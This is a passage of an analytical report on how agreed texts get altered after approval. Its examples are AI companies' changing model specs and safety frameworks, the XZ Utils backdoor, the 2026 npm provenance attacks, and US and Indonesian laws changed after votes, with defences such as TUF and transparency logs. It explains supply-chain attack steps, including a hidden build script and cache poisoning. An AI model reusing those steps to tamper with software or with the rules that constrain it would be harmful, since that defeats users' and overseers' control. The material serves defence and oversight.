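| EU Code | AI Act duties since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Record what changed and why, with a version number and date, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

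SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether the developer is following its framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties.

The duty to justify changes has limited force. The company makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. It can work under the new version for up to 30 days before anyone outside sees it, and no official has to find the justification convincing. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. European fines could be far larger, but under the Code, regulators receive the full framework and the public is promised a summary at most.

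OpenAI did not change its Preparedness Framework by demoting the side-effects principle, so SB 53 did not require it to justify the demotion. The European Code comes closer to covering rulebooks. Companies that have signed it must give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. European officials can therefore compare the confidential description with the public one. Nobody outside xAI could make that comparison when Grok's published prompts left out the lines that mattered. Officials still depend on the company to describe its model truthfully.

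### Edits that outsiders found

Before these duties existed, companies sometimes changed their policies with little or no notice. In January 2024 The Intercept reported that OpenAI had dropped an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, which govern its customers. OpenAI had announced the rewrite but described it as making the document clearer and more readable, so a reader who relied on the announcement would not have learned that the ban was gone. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, and pointed out that the new text still prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or harm people.

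In March 2025, the Midas Project, an American non-profit that monitors AI companies, found that Anthropic had removed from its website, without announcement, voluntary safety commitments it made to the Biden administration in 2023. Only after press reports did Anthropic say that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing where its work matched them. The removal may well have been routine tidying of a web page, but a company quietly abandoning its commitments would have made the same edit.

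A changelog can also omit changes. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it published a list of the main changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, compared the versions and pointed out a change that the list omitted. OpenAI had narrowed its commitment to run safety tests on fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose.

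Some trackers now make such comparisons automatically. ConductAtlas (2026) stores successive copies of company pages with a hash of each. One of its entries covers OpenAI's Safety Standards page between 19 August and 5 September 2026, when links to several system cards (the safety reports that accompany models) disappeared from a list and a "Load more" button appeared. ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity, probably correctly, since the button suggests that the links were only hidden behind it. A tracker like this will flag many harmless edits for each serious one, so somebody still has to read the flagged edits. It also misses any change that a company makes and reverses between two visits.

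### Whether publication forces changes into the open

OpenAI argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". This is true of some commitments. For example, the company has promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. To withdraw that promise, it would have to delete it from a repository that thousands of people can read and whose old versions others have copied. An executive who wanted to break the promise would have to either delete it publicly, which would be embarrassing, or break it secretly.

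The side-effects amendment fits the argument less well. OpenAI stated the change explicitly in its changelog, but made it in a revision that also moved and reworded much of the document. Mowshowitz needed a specially prepared comparison to work through the revision, and many of the edits were only rephrasings. Reviewers at xAI missed a line about Musk that was reportedly also part of a larger update. Releasing changes of authority level separately from changes of wording would make amendments like this one much easier to find.

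The argument also covers only what OpenAI publishes. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that the public text might not include every detail. It also allowed system-level rules to come from "detailed policies" or from system messages, whose contents developers may never see. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes in these ways, but outsiders have no changelog for them. Its January 2026 release notes record a new personality prompt for one ChatGPT model and describe the intended effect, but don't include the prompt itself. The Spec describes the models behind OpenAI's products, so the public can't learn from it what instructions the company gives to models that only its own staff use.

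The effect of a rule can also change while its wording stays the same. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The dispute was over what the existing text meant, so a version history could not have settled it. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law to interpret it. But unlike courts, which publish their rulings and the names of the judges, OpenAI does not publish its internal decisions about what the Spec means. Companies also have few outside standards to follow. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International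 Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance even on how to write a model spec.

The most serious difficulty is that OpenAI writes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. In October 2025 and again in October 2026, the company acknowledged that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the text. This gap is probably unavoidable with present training methods, but it means that a user who sees a model break a published rule cannot tell whether the cause is unfinished training, an ordinary mistake, a confidential policy or an insider's edit.

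## The XZ Utils backdoor and the defences of software distribution

Software distributors face much the same problem as the water utility. Developers agree on a text, the source code, and millions of machines should run a program built only from that text. Programmers have worked on this problem in public for decades and have built tools for nearly every step of an authoring pipeline. In 2024, people discovered an attack on a small compression program by one of its official maintainers, whom those tools are built to trust.

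XZ Utils compresses files on Linux and similar operating systems. Lasse Collin had worked on it since 2005 and maintained it in his spare time without pay. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, relied on it. Security databases list the attack as CVE-2024-3094.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

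On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement to the project's mailing list. More followed, and Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) found nothing wrong with them, even in retrospect. Tan eventually wrote more than 500 patches for several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

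In April 2022 someone using the name "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of the patches. A "Dennis Ens" joined in a month later. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that XZ was an "unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand part of the project to someone else. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake identities, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

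By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Tan was changing the code directly by December 2022 and made a first release in March 2023. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. Tan also gained control of the channels through which others might have raised an alarm. Bug reports now went to both maintainers, and OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests free software for errors, sent its findings on XZ to Tan.

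In July 2023 Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to stop testing a feature of XZ that the backdoor would later need. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a bot confirmed that Tan was a listed contact with a record of contributions and labelled the request ready to merge. OSS-Fuzz quickly accepted it. The bot's check worked as intended, since the request came from an official maintainer.

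Tan had become an insider without breaking into anything or stealing Collin's key. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* gives the root cause as "control handoff", meaning that the owner gave the attacker access. Collin did consent, but under pressure and on false information, so the takeover began with something closer to corruption than to tampering.

### A package that differed from the public source

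Anyone could read XZ's repository, which had a full version history, but most Linux distributions built their copies from a release package, a compressed archive that a maintainer prepared on their own computer and uploaded. Such packages routinely contain extra files that tools generate, so people expected them to differ somewhat from the repository.

On 23 February 2024 Tan added several test files to the repository. They looked like the damaged archives that any compression project needs for testing, but contained hidden program code. The next day Tan released version 5.6.0. Its package included an altered build script that was not in the repository. When a distribution compiled the package, the script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the finished program.

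The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the software administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH in a way that made it load part of XZ, which it does not otherwise use. The backdoor replaced the function that checks a user's key during login. Only someone with the attacker's secret key could use the backdoor, which let them run any command on the server without logging in.

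Collin later confirmed on his Tukaani project's website that Tan had created and signed the backdoored packages. A distribution that checked the signatures would therefore have found them valid.

Tan then urged distributions to adopt the new version, writing to a Fedora developer and later filing a request with Ubuntu. An account called Hans Jansen, which had contributed the feature that the backdoor needed, asked Debian to update. The attacker may have been in a hurry, because in early March the developers of systemd, through which OpenSSH loaded XZ, accepted a change that would have stopped this loading once distributions adopted it.

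### A delay of half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins on his test installation of Debian were using too much processor time. He had also seen errors from a memory-checking tool. Failed logins took 0.807 seconds after the XZ update, compared with 0.299 seconds before it. In his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he wrote that he had first suspected Debian's package, then found the malicious code in the packages that XZ itself had published.

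The backdoor was slow because it searched the computer's memory for the functions to replace. Freund might not have noticed anything if the search had been faster. The attacker had also tried to make investigation harder. The script added the backdoor only during builds of Debian or Red Hat-style packages, and the backdoor stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools.

Other people had already seen memory errors from the new version in Red Hat's distributions, starting on 4 March. Tan, who was responsible for handling such reports, published a false explanation and then removed the errors by replacing the hidden files. Version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, contained the improved backdoor. An insider who handles the complaints can use them to hide the tampering better.

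Freund found the backdoor less than five weeks after the first malicious release. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux, including Debian's testing branch and the Fedora 40 beta. Lins and colleagues knew of no evidence that the attacker had used it. They guessed from the length and complexity of the operation that a sophisticated organisation with stable funding was responsible.

### Separate keys and expiry dates

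The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for delivering updates safely even if an attacker controls the download server or steals some of the keys. Publishers of legislation have adopted it too. TUF's *Roles and metadata* divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | Main attack it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for each role, and how many of them must sign | Adding an unauthorised approver |
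| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Altering a file or inventing one |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the current lists of files | Combining old files with new ones |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with a short expiry date | Withholding an update |

The root file sets a signature threshold for each role, so every role can use k-of-n approval. The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. At the water utility, for example, a chlorine committee could have keys that are valid only for files in the chlorine folder, and a guardian AI would reject the committee's signature on a rule about pumps.

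TUF blocks a rollback to last year's chlorine limit because each signed list has a version number and the guardian stores the highest one it has accepted. If it has accepted version 12, it refuses version 11. A newly installed guardian has no stored number to compare, but each list also has an expiry date, so it will probably reject the old list as expired.

The snapshot prevents a subtler rollback, in which an attacker combines this year's chlorine rule with last year's definition of "operator on duty". Both files would carry genuine signatures, even though the committee never approved them together.

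An attacker can also withhold the new file, so that the plant goes on enforcing an old rule whose signatures are all valid. TUF therefore makes the timestamp file expire quickly, perhaps after one day, and a computer re-signs it automatically. A guardian that cannot obtain a fresh timestamp can detect that something is wrong, though it still doesn't have the new rule. The utility has to decide in advance whether a guardian in this position should carry on, apply stricter limits or shut down the pumps. The guardian also needs a reliable clock, because someone who sets the clock back can make an expired file look current.

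The timestamp key has to stay on a connected computer, where it is easiest to steal, while the other keys can stay offline. A thief with only the timestamp key could make an old snapshot look fresh until the snapshot expired, but could not sign a new rule.

Most of this would have been useless against Tan, because Tan was an authorised signer releasing a new version. A threshold requiring both maintainers to sign every release might have helped, because Collin could have prepared his own package from the repository and compared it with Tan's. But he was already struggling to keep up, and this would have added to his work and caused more of the delays that people were complaining about. With a larger team, the attacker could have tried to get several invented people appointed.

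Protection against rollback also complicates repair. Debian's installer treats a higher version number as newer, so when Debian withdrew the backdoored version, it had to republish older code as "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1". Similarly, TUF keyholders can restore an old rule for honest reasons, but they must sign a new list that points to the old file and has a higher version number.

### Who did each step, and who reviewed it

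A framework called in-toto detects tampering between the steps of a pipeline. The project's owner signs a plan, called a layout, which lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files may go in and come out. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A program then checks that the right people signed and that each step began with exactly what the previous step produced. The utility could use in-toto to check that the programmer translated the same text that the committee had approved.

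For XZ, a layout would probably have named Tan as the person who made the release package. Tan's record would have shown a build script that was not in the repository. Whether the check failed would have depended on how strict the layout was. Release packages normally contained many generated files, and a layout that allowed them all would have allowed the malicious script too. A strict layout would have specified how to generate each file and assigned that work to a machine or person other than Tan. But as a maintainer, Tan might have had the authority to change the layout.

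SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements that a project can meet and prove to others. Its source track covers how people change the code. The lower levels require version control, a preserved history and technical controls that enforce the project's own rules. The top level requires two trusted people to agree to each change. According to SLSA (2026), the source track also produces evidence of how each change was made, such as whether it met the review requirements and which identities took part. A distribution could then refuse any release that lacked this evidence.

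Two-party review would have stopped Tan from changing the repository alone. This would have made the attack harder, but there is reason to doubt that it would have prevented it. In 2021 Tan proposed a change to another project, libarchive, that replaced a safe function with a less secure one. A maintainer there approved it without noticing anything suspicious, although Lins and colleagues are not sure that it was part of the attack. In February 2024 a tiny deliberate error in XZ disabled a security feature of Linux, and the record lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error, though Tan may have forged the entry.

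Reviewers also could not check the hidden code by reading it. According to a note in the repository, written long before Tan arrived, many of the test files had been made by hand and had no better source than the files themselves. Lins and colleagues suggest storing the commands that generate test files instead, so that reviewers can read them. The altered build script was never in the repository, so even reviewing every change there would not have covered it.

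The two reviewers also have to be different people. To check this, Debian's package maintainers meet in person and inspect identity documents before they sign one another's keys. Lins and colleagues consider a digital equivalent for anyone promoted to maintainer, but point out that people can steal identities, or bribe or extort the real holders. Publishing names could also endanger developers of privacy tools in some countries.

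### Letting strangers rebuild the file

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Strangers can then build the program themselves and compare hashes with the official copy. They don't have to trust the developer's computer or each other, and one honest rebuilder is enough to reveal a difference. The utility could use this method to translate its rules. Two teams would run the same translation program on the committee's text, and the guardian would load the result only if the hashes matched. An AI agent whose wording varied between runs would be unsuitable for this step.

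This defence would have failed against XZ if the rebuilders had started from the release package, as distributions usually did. They would all have run the same malicious script and built the same backdoored program, so their hashes would have matched. Rebuilders have to start from the source code that people reviewed. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages on which popular internet-facing software depends. Only 10 came directly from the archive that a hosting site generates automatically from the repository, and for 9 they could not identify the exact origin of the code.

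After the discovery, Arch Linux and Haiku began to take XZ's code from the repository. That would have stopped this backdoor, since the hidden code did nothing without the script, which was not in the repository. An attacker could still put the whole backdoor in the repository, but it would then be visible to anyone who reads the version history.

Comparing compiled programs may also help when the source code is misleading. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on compiled copies of XZ 5.4.7 and the backdoored 5.6.0. Language models summarised the differences, then judged from the summaries whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 correctly judged that they were, whether it used its own summaries or those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini reached the correct answer from GPT-5's summaries but judged the changes harmless from its own. The attack was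 already famous, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on an unknown one, though models have become much more capable since the test.

### Transparency logs

A keyholder can publish one signed file and secretly sign a different one for a particular victim. Transparency logs make this harder to hide.

The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, covers the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached a real website, such as a bank's. An attacker who compromises a company that issues certificates can obtain a false one. Major browsers therefore require evidence that public logs have accepted a certificate, and the bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested. Rekor is a similar log for software. It belongs to Sigstore, a free service that gives developers and automated systems short-lived signing certificates, so they have no permanent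 key for an attacker to steal.

Such a log arranges its entries in a hash tree. Take four entries, A, B, C and D, and let H be a function that computes a hash. The log computes

a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)

ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d)

root = H(ab, cd)

and signs the root. Changing any entry changes its hash, then the hash above it, and finally the root. Someone who has kept only the root, which is typically 32 bytes long, can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log.

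To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies two hashes, d and ab, which form an inclusion proof. A guardian that has received file C computes c itself, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and checks whether the result equals the signed root. Faking an inclusion proof for a file that is not in the log would require finding different inputs that produce the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for the hash functions in use.

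Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. With n entries, a proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A proof over a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a proof over a billion needs 30. Even a small controller on a pump could check such a proof without downloading the log.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose a watcher saved the root H(ab, c) when the log held A, B and C. After the operator adds D, the new root is H(ab, H(c, d)). The operator supplies ab, c and d. The watcher checks that ab and c give the old root, and that the same two values with d give the new one. If the operator had replaced B, ab would be different in the new tree, and no single value would fit both roots. These proofs also grow only with the logarithm of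 the log's size.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the plant with a weakened chlorine rule and one for the public without it. Each log would pass both kinds of check. Watchers can detect this by comparing the roots they have received. Alternatively, the guardian can accept only roots that several independent organisations have also signed, which is k-of-n approval applied to the log.

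If an insider signs a false chlorine rule with the utility's key and logs it, every guardian will receive a valid inclusion proof. To catch the false rule, the utility would need a person or program outside the insider's control to compare every new log entry with the committee's decisions and raise the alarm before the plants install the file.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* suggests that transparency logs would have made a backdoor like XZ's much harder to activate covertly. A log of signatures alone would probably have made little difference, because Tan signed the packages openly and Collin, watching the log, would have seen an expected release from his co-maintainer. Lins and colleagues propose a more useful entry that would record the released file's hash and the exact version of the source it supposedly came from. Anyone could then rebuild the file from that source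 and compare the two. This could have exposed Tan's script within hours, but only if XZ had first stopped shipping packages that differed from the repository for innocent reasons.

### Malicious packages with valid records, 2026

After the XZ backdoor, Lins and colleagues recommended, among other remedies, building release packages in an automated pipeline defined by public code instead of on a developer's own computer. In 2026 attackers repeatedly used such pipelines against their owners.

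TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries that developers download from npm, a public package collection owned by GitHub. npm's trusted publishing feature lets a project's automated release process publish packages with a temporary credential. Sigstore signs a provenance record stating which repository and process built each package. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, all with valid provenance records.

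They had begun a day earlier by proposing a change to TanStack's code. Nobody had to accept the proposal, because one of the project's automated checks ran code from any proposal with some of the project's privileges. The attackers' code used those privileges to put malicious files in a shared cache, a store of downloaded components that speeds up later work. When a maintainer merged unrelated work, the project's release process loaded the poisoned cache. The malicious code then read the temporary credential from the machine's memory and sent its packages directly to npm. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the project's tests failed and its official publishing step never ran.

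The provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository and its usual release process as the source of the packages. Several reports described the records as meeting SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA replied that npm's records reach only Level 2, which does not require a platform to isolate one build from another, and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from tampering with another's cache. Level 3 would not have stopped Tan, because it does not require the source to be free of malicious code.

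Independent rebuilders would have done better here than against XZ. TanStack's source code was clean, so rebuilding it on a separate machine would have produced a different file from the published one. SLSA also points out that both release runs had ended in failure. Nobody at TanStack was watching for packages published from failed runs, and according to SLSA, an alert for them would have caught the attack within minutes.

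InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that outside researchers noticed the malicious packages in about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that detection could have taken much longer if the malware had not broken its tests. The malware used stolen credentials to copy itself into its victims' own packages, and by the end of the day it had reached 169 npm packages, including software from the AI company Mistral. These attackers were conspicuous because they wanted to steal as many passwords as they could, quickly, but someone who wanted to weaken one safety rule would have reason to be as patient as Tan.

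Three weeks later an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to bypass code review and publish at least 32 malicious packages. These also had valid provenance records. In the sample that Unit 42 examined, one file had grown from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes. The file passed the signature check, but a crude check on file size would have flagged it.

### What npm changed

GitHub closed the route the attackers had used against TanStack. Since June, it has generally blocked automated tasks that outsiders can trigger from writing to the shared cache for a project's main code, though they can still read it, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). TanStack removed the unsafe checks, emptied its caches and tightened its publishing process.

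npm also introduced an approval step. With staged publishing, which The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reported as generally available in May, the automated process uploads a package to a waiting area. A maintainer then has to approve it with two-factor authentication, for example a password and a security key. An attacker who controls the pipeline can no longer publish without this approval. In September, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) made staging the default permission for trusted publishing, although projects can still choose to publish directly.

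Some programmers want npm to let authors sign their own packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes a debate in which one of them recalled buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. A password reset would then have let them send code to about 70,000 companies. An author's signature could stop that attack if the key was not stored in the same email account. Another commenter replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and updates take longer to reach users. XZ supports this view, since its packages had an author's signature and the delay before stable Linux versions adopted them gave Freund time to find the backdoor.

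Attacks with valid provenance records have continued. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool, all with valid provenance, as Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, described another case in September.

Staged publishing requires only one maintainer's approval, which Tan could have given, so it is not a two-person rule. According to its documentation, npm is also gradually rolling out a feature that lets a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with a single authentication. The documentation advises maintainers to inspect the contents as needed before approving them, but the procedure does not check whether they did.

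## Laws altered after the vote, and signed legal texts

Legislatures had to get an agreed text into force unchanged long before anyone signed software. The US Constitution requires the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president to approve exactly the same words. When one chamber passes a bill, its staff prepare an official copy, the engrossed bill, and send it to the other chamber. Once both have passed it, staff prepare a final copy, the enrolled bill, which the presiding officers of both chambers sign before the president does. Staff therefore handle the text at least twice after members have voted on it. In two American laws from 2005 and an Indonesian one from 2020, the text changed after legislators had voted on it.

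### A road project rewritten after the vote

In July 2005 both chambers of Congress approved a $286.4 billion highway bill with 6,371 earmarks, which set money aside for particular projects. One earmark gave Lee County, Florida, $10 million for "widening and improvements" to Interstate 75. By the time the president signed the bill, the money was for a "Coconut Road Interchange" on that highway. Crabtree (2007), in *Mica seeking to cut pork at Coconut Road*, quoted both versions and wrote that the enrollment clerk had presumably made the change. The amount stayed the same, so adding up the bill's costs would not have revealed it.

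Don Young, an Alaska Republican, chaired the House committee responsible for the bill. According to Roll Call's *Young Defends Coconut Road Project* (2008), he admitted that an aide had arranged the change, apparently by giving the clerk spoken instructions. He also told the House that enrollment "is not a process I own or control" and pointed to other changes that staff had made at the same stage. If clerks regularly make minor corrections to bills after a vote, they have little reason to question another request from committee staff, and a spoken request leaves no record.

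Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors public spending, pointed to a fundraiser that local developers held for Young five months before the earmark became law. It raised nearly $40,000. One guest owned 4,000 acres beside Coconut Road, and an interchange would have made the land much more valuable. This suggests a motive but does not prove that anyone paid for the change. Prosecutors never charged Young.

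Local planners were the first to ask questions, because some of them had never requested an interchange. The head of a Florida transport planning organisation asked Darla Letourneau, a retired federal budget expert, to investigate. Her report came out in August 2007, two years after the vote, according to *Young accused of altering earmark* (2007). Talking Points Memo reporters then checked every earmark in the bill and found no other substantive change after passage (*1 in 6,371*). Anyone could have made this comparison in 2005, but it was tedious and nobody was responsible for doing it.

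Lee County's officials voted several times not to use the money. Congress corrected the earmark in 2008, after the Senate debated how to investigate the change (Congressional Record, 2008). Senator Tom Coburn wanted a special committee of both chambers. Senator Mel Martinez of Florida supported this, arguing that the change might be reprehensible without being criminal and that Congress needed to know how it had happened to prevent another. Senator Barbara Boxer objected that the Constitution did not let senators investigate members of the House, and proposed a Justice Department review instead. Her amendment passed by 64 votes to 28. Coburn's received a majority, 49 to 43, but failed because it needed 60 votes.

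In the final act, Congress therefore told the Justice Department to "review allegations of impropriety" (quoted in ENR's *SAFETEA-LU Corrections Bill Clears Congress*). Prosecutors look for crimes and have no duty to explain to the public how a conversation with a clerk could alter a bill, or to redesign the procedure that allowed it.

### Thirteen months or thirty-six

A copying mistake changed the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005. In *Public Citizen v. United States District Court for the District of Columbia* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the events as the plaintiff described them and calls the facts largely undisputed.

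The Senate passed a version of the bill under which Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, would pay for certain medical equipment for 13 months. A Senate clerk preparing the engrossed bill for the House wrote 36 months by mistake, and the House passed that text. When the bill returned to the Senate for enrollment, the clerk noticed the error and changed the number back to 13. The presiding officers of both chambers signed this version, although the House had not passed it, and President George W. Bush signed it on 8 February 2006.

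Nobody seems to have acted in bad faith, but the clerk's second edit is more troubling than the first because it was deliberate. The clerk knew what the Senate had meant and restored it, but this changed a text that the House had approved, and the House did not vote again. This is like fixing a bug in a software release after one of its two required reviewers has signed off on it.

About six weeks later Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued. It had no particular interest in medical equipment, but it files many cases, and the same act raised the fee for filing a civil case in a federal district court from $250 to $350. It argued that the whole act was invalid because no single text had passed both chambers. Others sued too, and by December 2007 every district court that had decided one of these cases had dismissed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutionality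 of the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005* (2007).

### Why American courts accept the signed copy

The courts relied on the enrolled bill rule, which the Supreme Court laid down in Marshall Field v. Clark in 1892. Importers who objected to customs duties argued that the Tariff Act of 1890 was invalid because a section that Congress had passed was missing from the enrolled bill. The Court refused to consider their evidence, which was the official record of proceedings and committee reports. Under the rule, the presiding officers' signatures on an enrolled bill are conclusive proof that Congress passed it.

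The D.C. Circuit applied this rule to the Deficit Reduction Act without deciding whether the two chambers had passed different texts. On its reading, the rule is meant to keep courts from asking that question, so a judge must dismiss the case even if the mismatch is obvious. The Second Circuit agreed in *OneSimpleLoan v. U.S. Secretary of Education* (2007), and the Supreme Court declined to hear Public Citizen's appeal that December.

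The rule does not stop courts from using outside evidence to work out what a law means, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1993. In 1990 the Court was also willing to examine whether a revenue bill began in the House, as the Constitution requires, and it said in a footnote that Marshall Field does not apply where "a constitutional provision is implicated". Public Citizen relied heavily on that footnote in its appeal, because the Constitution also requires both chambers to pass the same text. The D.C. Circuit admitted that the footnote was hard to understand but did not believe that the Supreme Court had used it to overturn a century-old rule.

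The main argument for finality is that people need to know what the law is. The Deficit Reduction Act changed Medicare and Medicaid, paid for hurricane relief and helped households buy converters for digital television. If a single wrong number could invalidate the whole act, any defendant or taxpayer could search old records for a discrepancy and ask a court to strike down a law that millions had relied on for years. The 1892 Court accepted that the rule would sometimes let a provision in "through mistake, or even fraud", and thought this far better than permanent uncertainty. It also thought that judges who inspected Congress's records would treat an equal branch of government as a subordinate.

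Congress can also correct its own mistakes. In *Conyers v. Bush* (2006), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cited another court's observation that, if the act were struck down, Congress might settle on one number and pass an otherwise identical bill. The plaintiffs would then have gained little by winning.

Critics reply that the Constitution requires both chambers to pass a bill before it becomes law, and the rule lets two signatures replace that passage. Zieve (2007), in *Appellate Court Ruling in Deficit Reduction Act Case*, a statement for Public Citizen, complained that the courts had failed to uphold this basic principle. The rule also depends heavily on officers who don't compare the texts. Requiring two signatures looks like a two-person rule, but both officers rely on the same clerk's copy. The two who signed the Deficit Reduction Act signed a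 version containing a number that the House had never approved. On the reasoning of these cases, the Coconut Road wording was equally secure from challenge, even though it was deliberate.

The argument from certainty is strong for a law that has been in force for 20 years, but much weaker in the first few weeks, when few people have relied on the text and a computer can compare two versions in seconds. A short period for challenges, after which the signed text became final, would keep most of the benefit of certainty. Courts could also strike out only the disputed provision. In the Public Citizen case, supporters of the act similarly argued that its valid parts, including the higher fee, could survive without that provision.

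A guardian AI has to follow something like the enrolled bill rule, because the controller on a pump can check the signatures on a file but not whether the committee approved the chlorine limit in it. But American courts follow the rule too, which leaves Congress to police its own clerks. At the water utility, someone outside the office that prepares the final file should have the power to examine the earlier versions and withdraw a file that doesn't match them.

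### Indonesia's court compares the texts

Indonesia's Job Creation Law amended dozens of existing laws. Parliament passed it on 5 October 2020, and several versions circulated afterwards. The copy that parliament sent to the president had 812 pages. A later copy from the State Secretariat, the office that prepares laws for the president's signature, had 1,187. The secretariat attributed the extra pages to formatting, but readers who compared the copies noticed that an article on oil and gas was missing from the later one. Officials replied that legislators had already agreed to drop the article and had left it in by mistake. If so, the secretariat, like the Senate clerk, corrected a text after the vote to match what it believed legislators had intended.

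Three individuals and three organisations challenged the procedure used to make Indonesia's Job Creation Law. In November 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled partly in their favour and declared the law conditionally unconstitutional. This was the first successful challenge to lawmaking procedure, according to PwC Indonesia's *Judicial Review on the Job Creation Law* (2021). One of the court's reasons was that the substance of some provisions had changed after parliament and the president jointly approved the bill. The court also objected to the lack of public participation and to amending so many laws in one bill, so the changes to the text might not have been enough on their own to justify the ruling.

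The court gave the government and parliament two years to correct the law, which stayed in force in the meantime but would become invalid if they failed, as TheIndonesia.co's *Omnibus law should be revised* (2021) reported. This largely avoids the sudden uncertainty that the American judges feared. However, the court then refused to hear complaints about the law's content, reasoning that its own ruling had changed what those complaints were about. Kompas' *Constitutional Court Inconsistent, Job Creation Law Chaotic* (2021) objected that this gave a defective law "constitutional impunity" for up to two years. In December 2022 the president replaced the law with an emergency regulation, which parliament approved the following year.

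A utility would find it hard to justify letting a guardian AI spend two years enforcing a rulebook known to be defective. The utility could return to the last undisputed version while it investigated, but that version might lack a rule the plant now needs.

### How publishers prove that a text is authentic

Most people now read the law on a screen, and a website is easier to alter than thousands of printed books. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for American states to adopt, completed the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act in 2011, and more than 20 states have enacted it. The act requires the publisher of an official electronic text to preserve it, keep it available to the public and give readers a way to authenticate it, but lets the publisher choose the technology. An authenticated copy counts as accurate unless somebody proves otherwise, which makes it easier to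 challenge than an enrolled bill.

The US Government Publishing Office, which publishes federal laws and bills, adds a digital signature to its PDF files. Ordinary PDF software checks the signature and displays a seal, or a warning if someone has changed the file. The signature does not show that the file matches what Congress voted for.

The Archive Framework (TAF) protects the whole history of a body of law. Open Law Library, a non-profit that helps governments publish their laws, created it in 2019 with the New York University laboratory of Justin Cappos, who had earlier developed TUF, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Preserving the Letter and the Context of the Law Through TAF* (2026). TUF rejects older versions of a file, but a court may need the exact wording of a law as it stood in 2015. In *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF*, Vaderna, Nikolić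 and colleagues (2026) explain how TAF extends TUF's protection to every past version.

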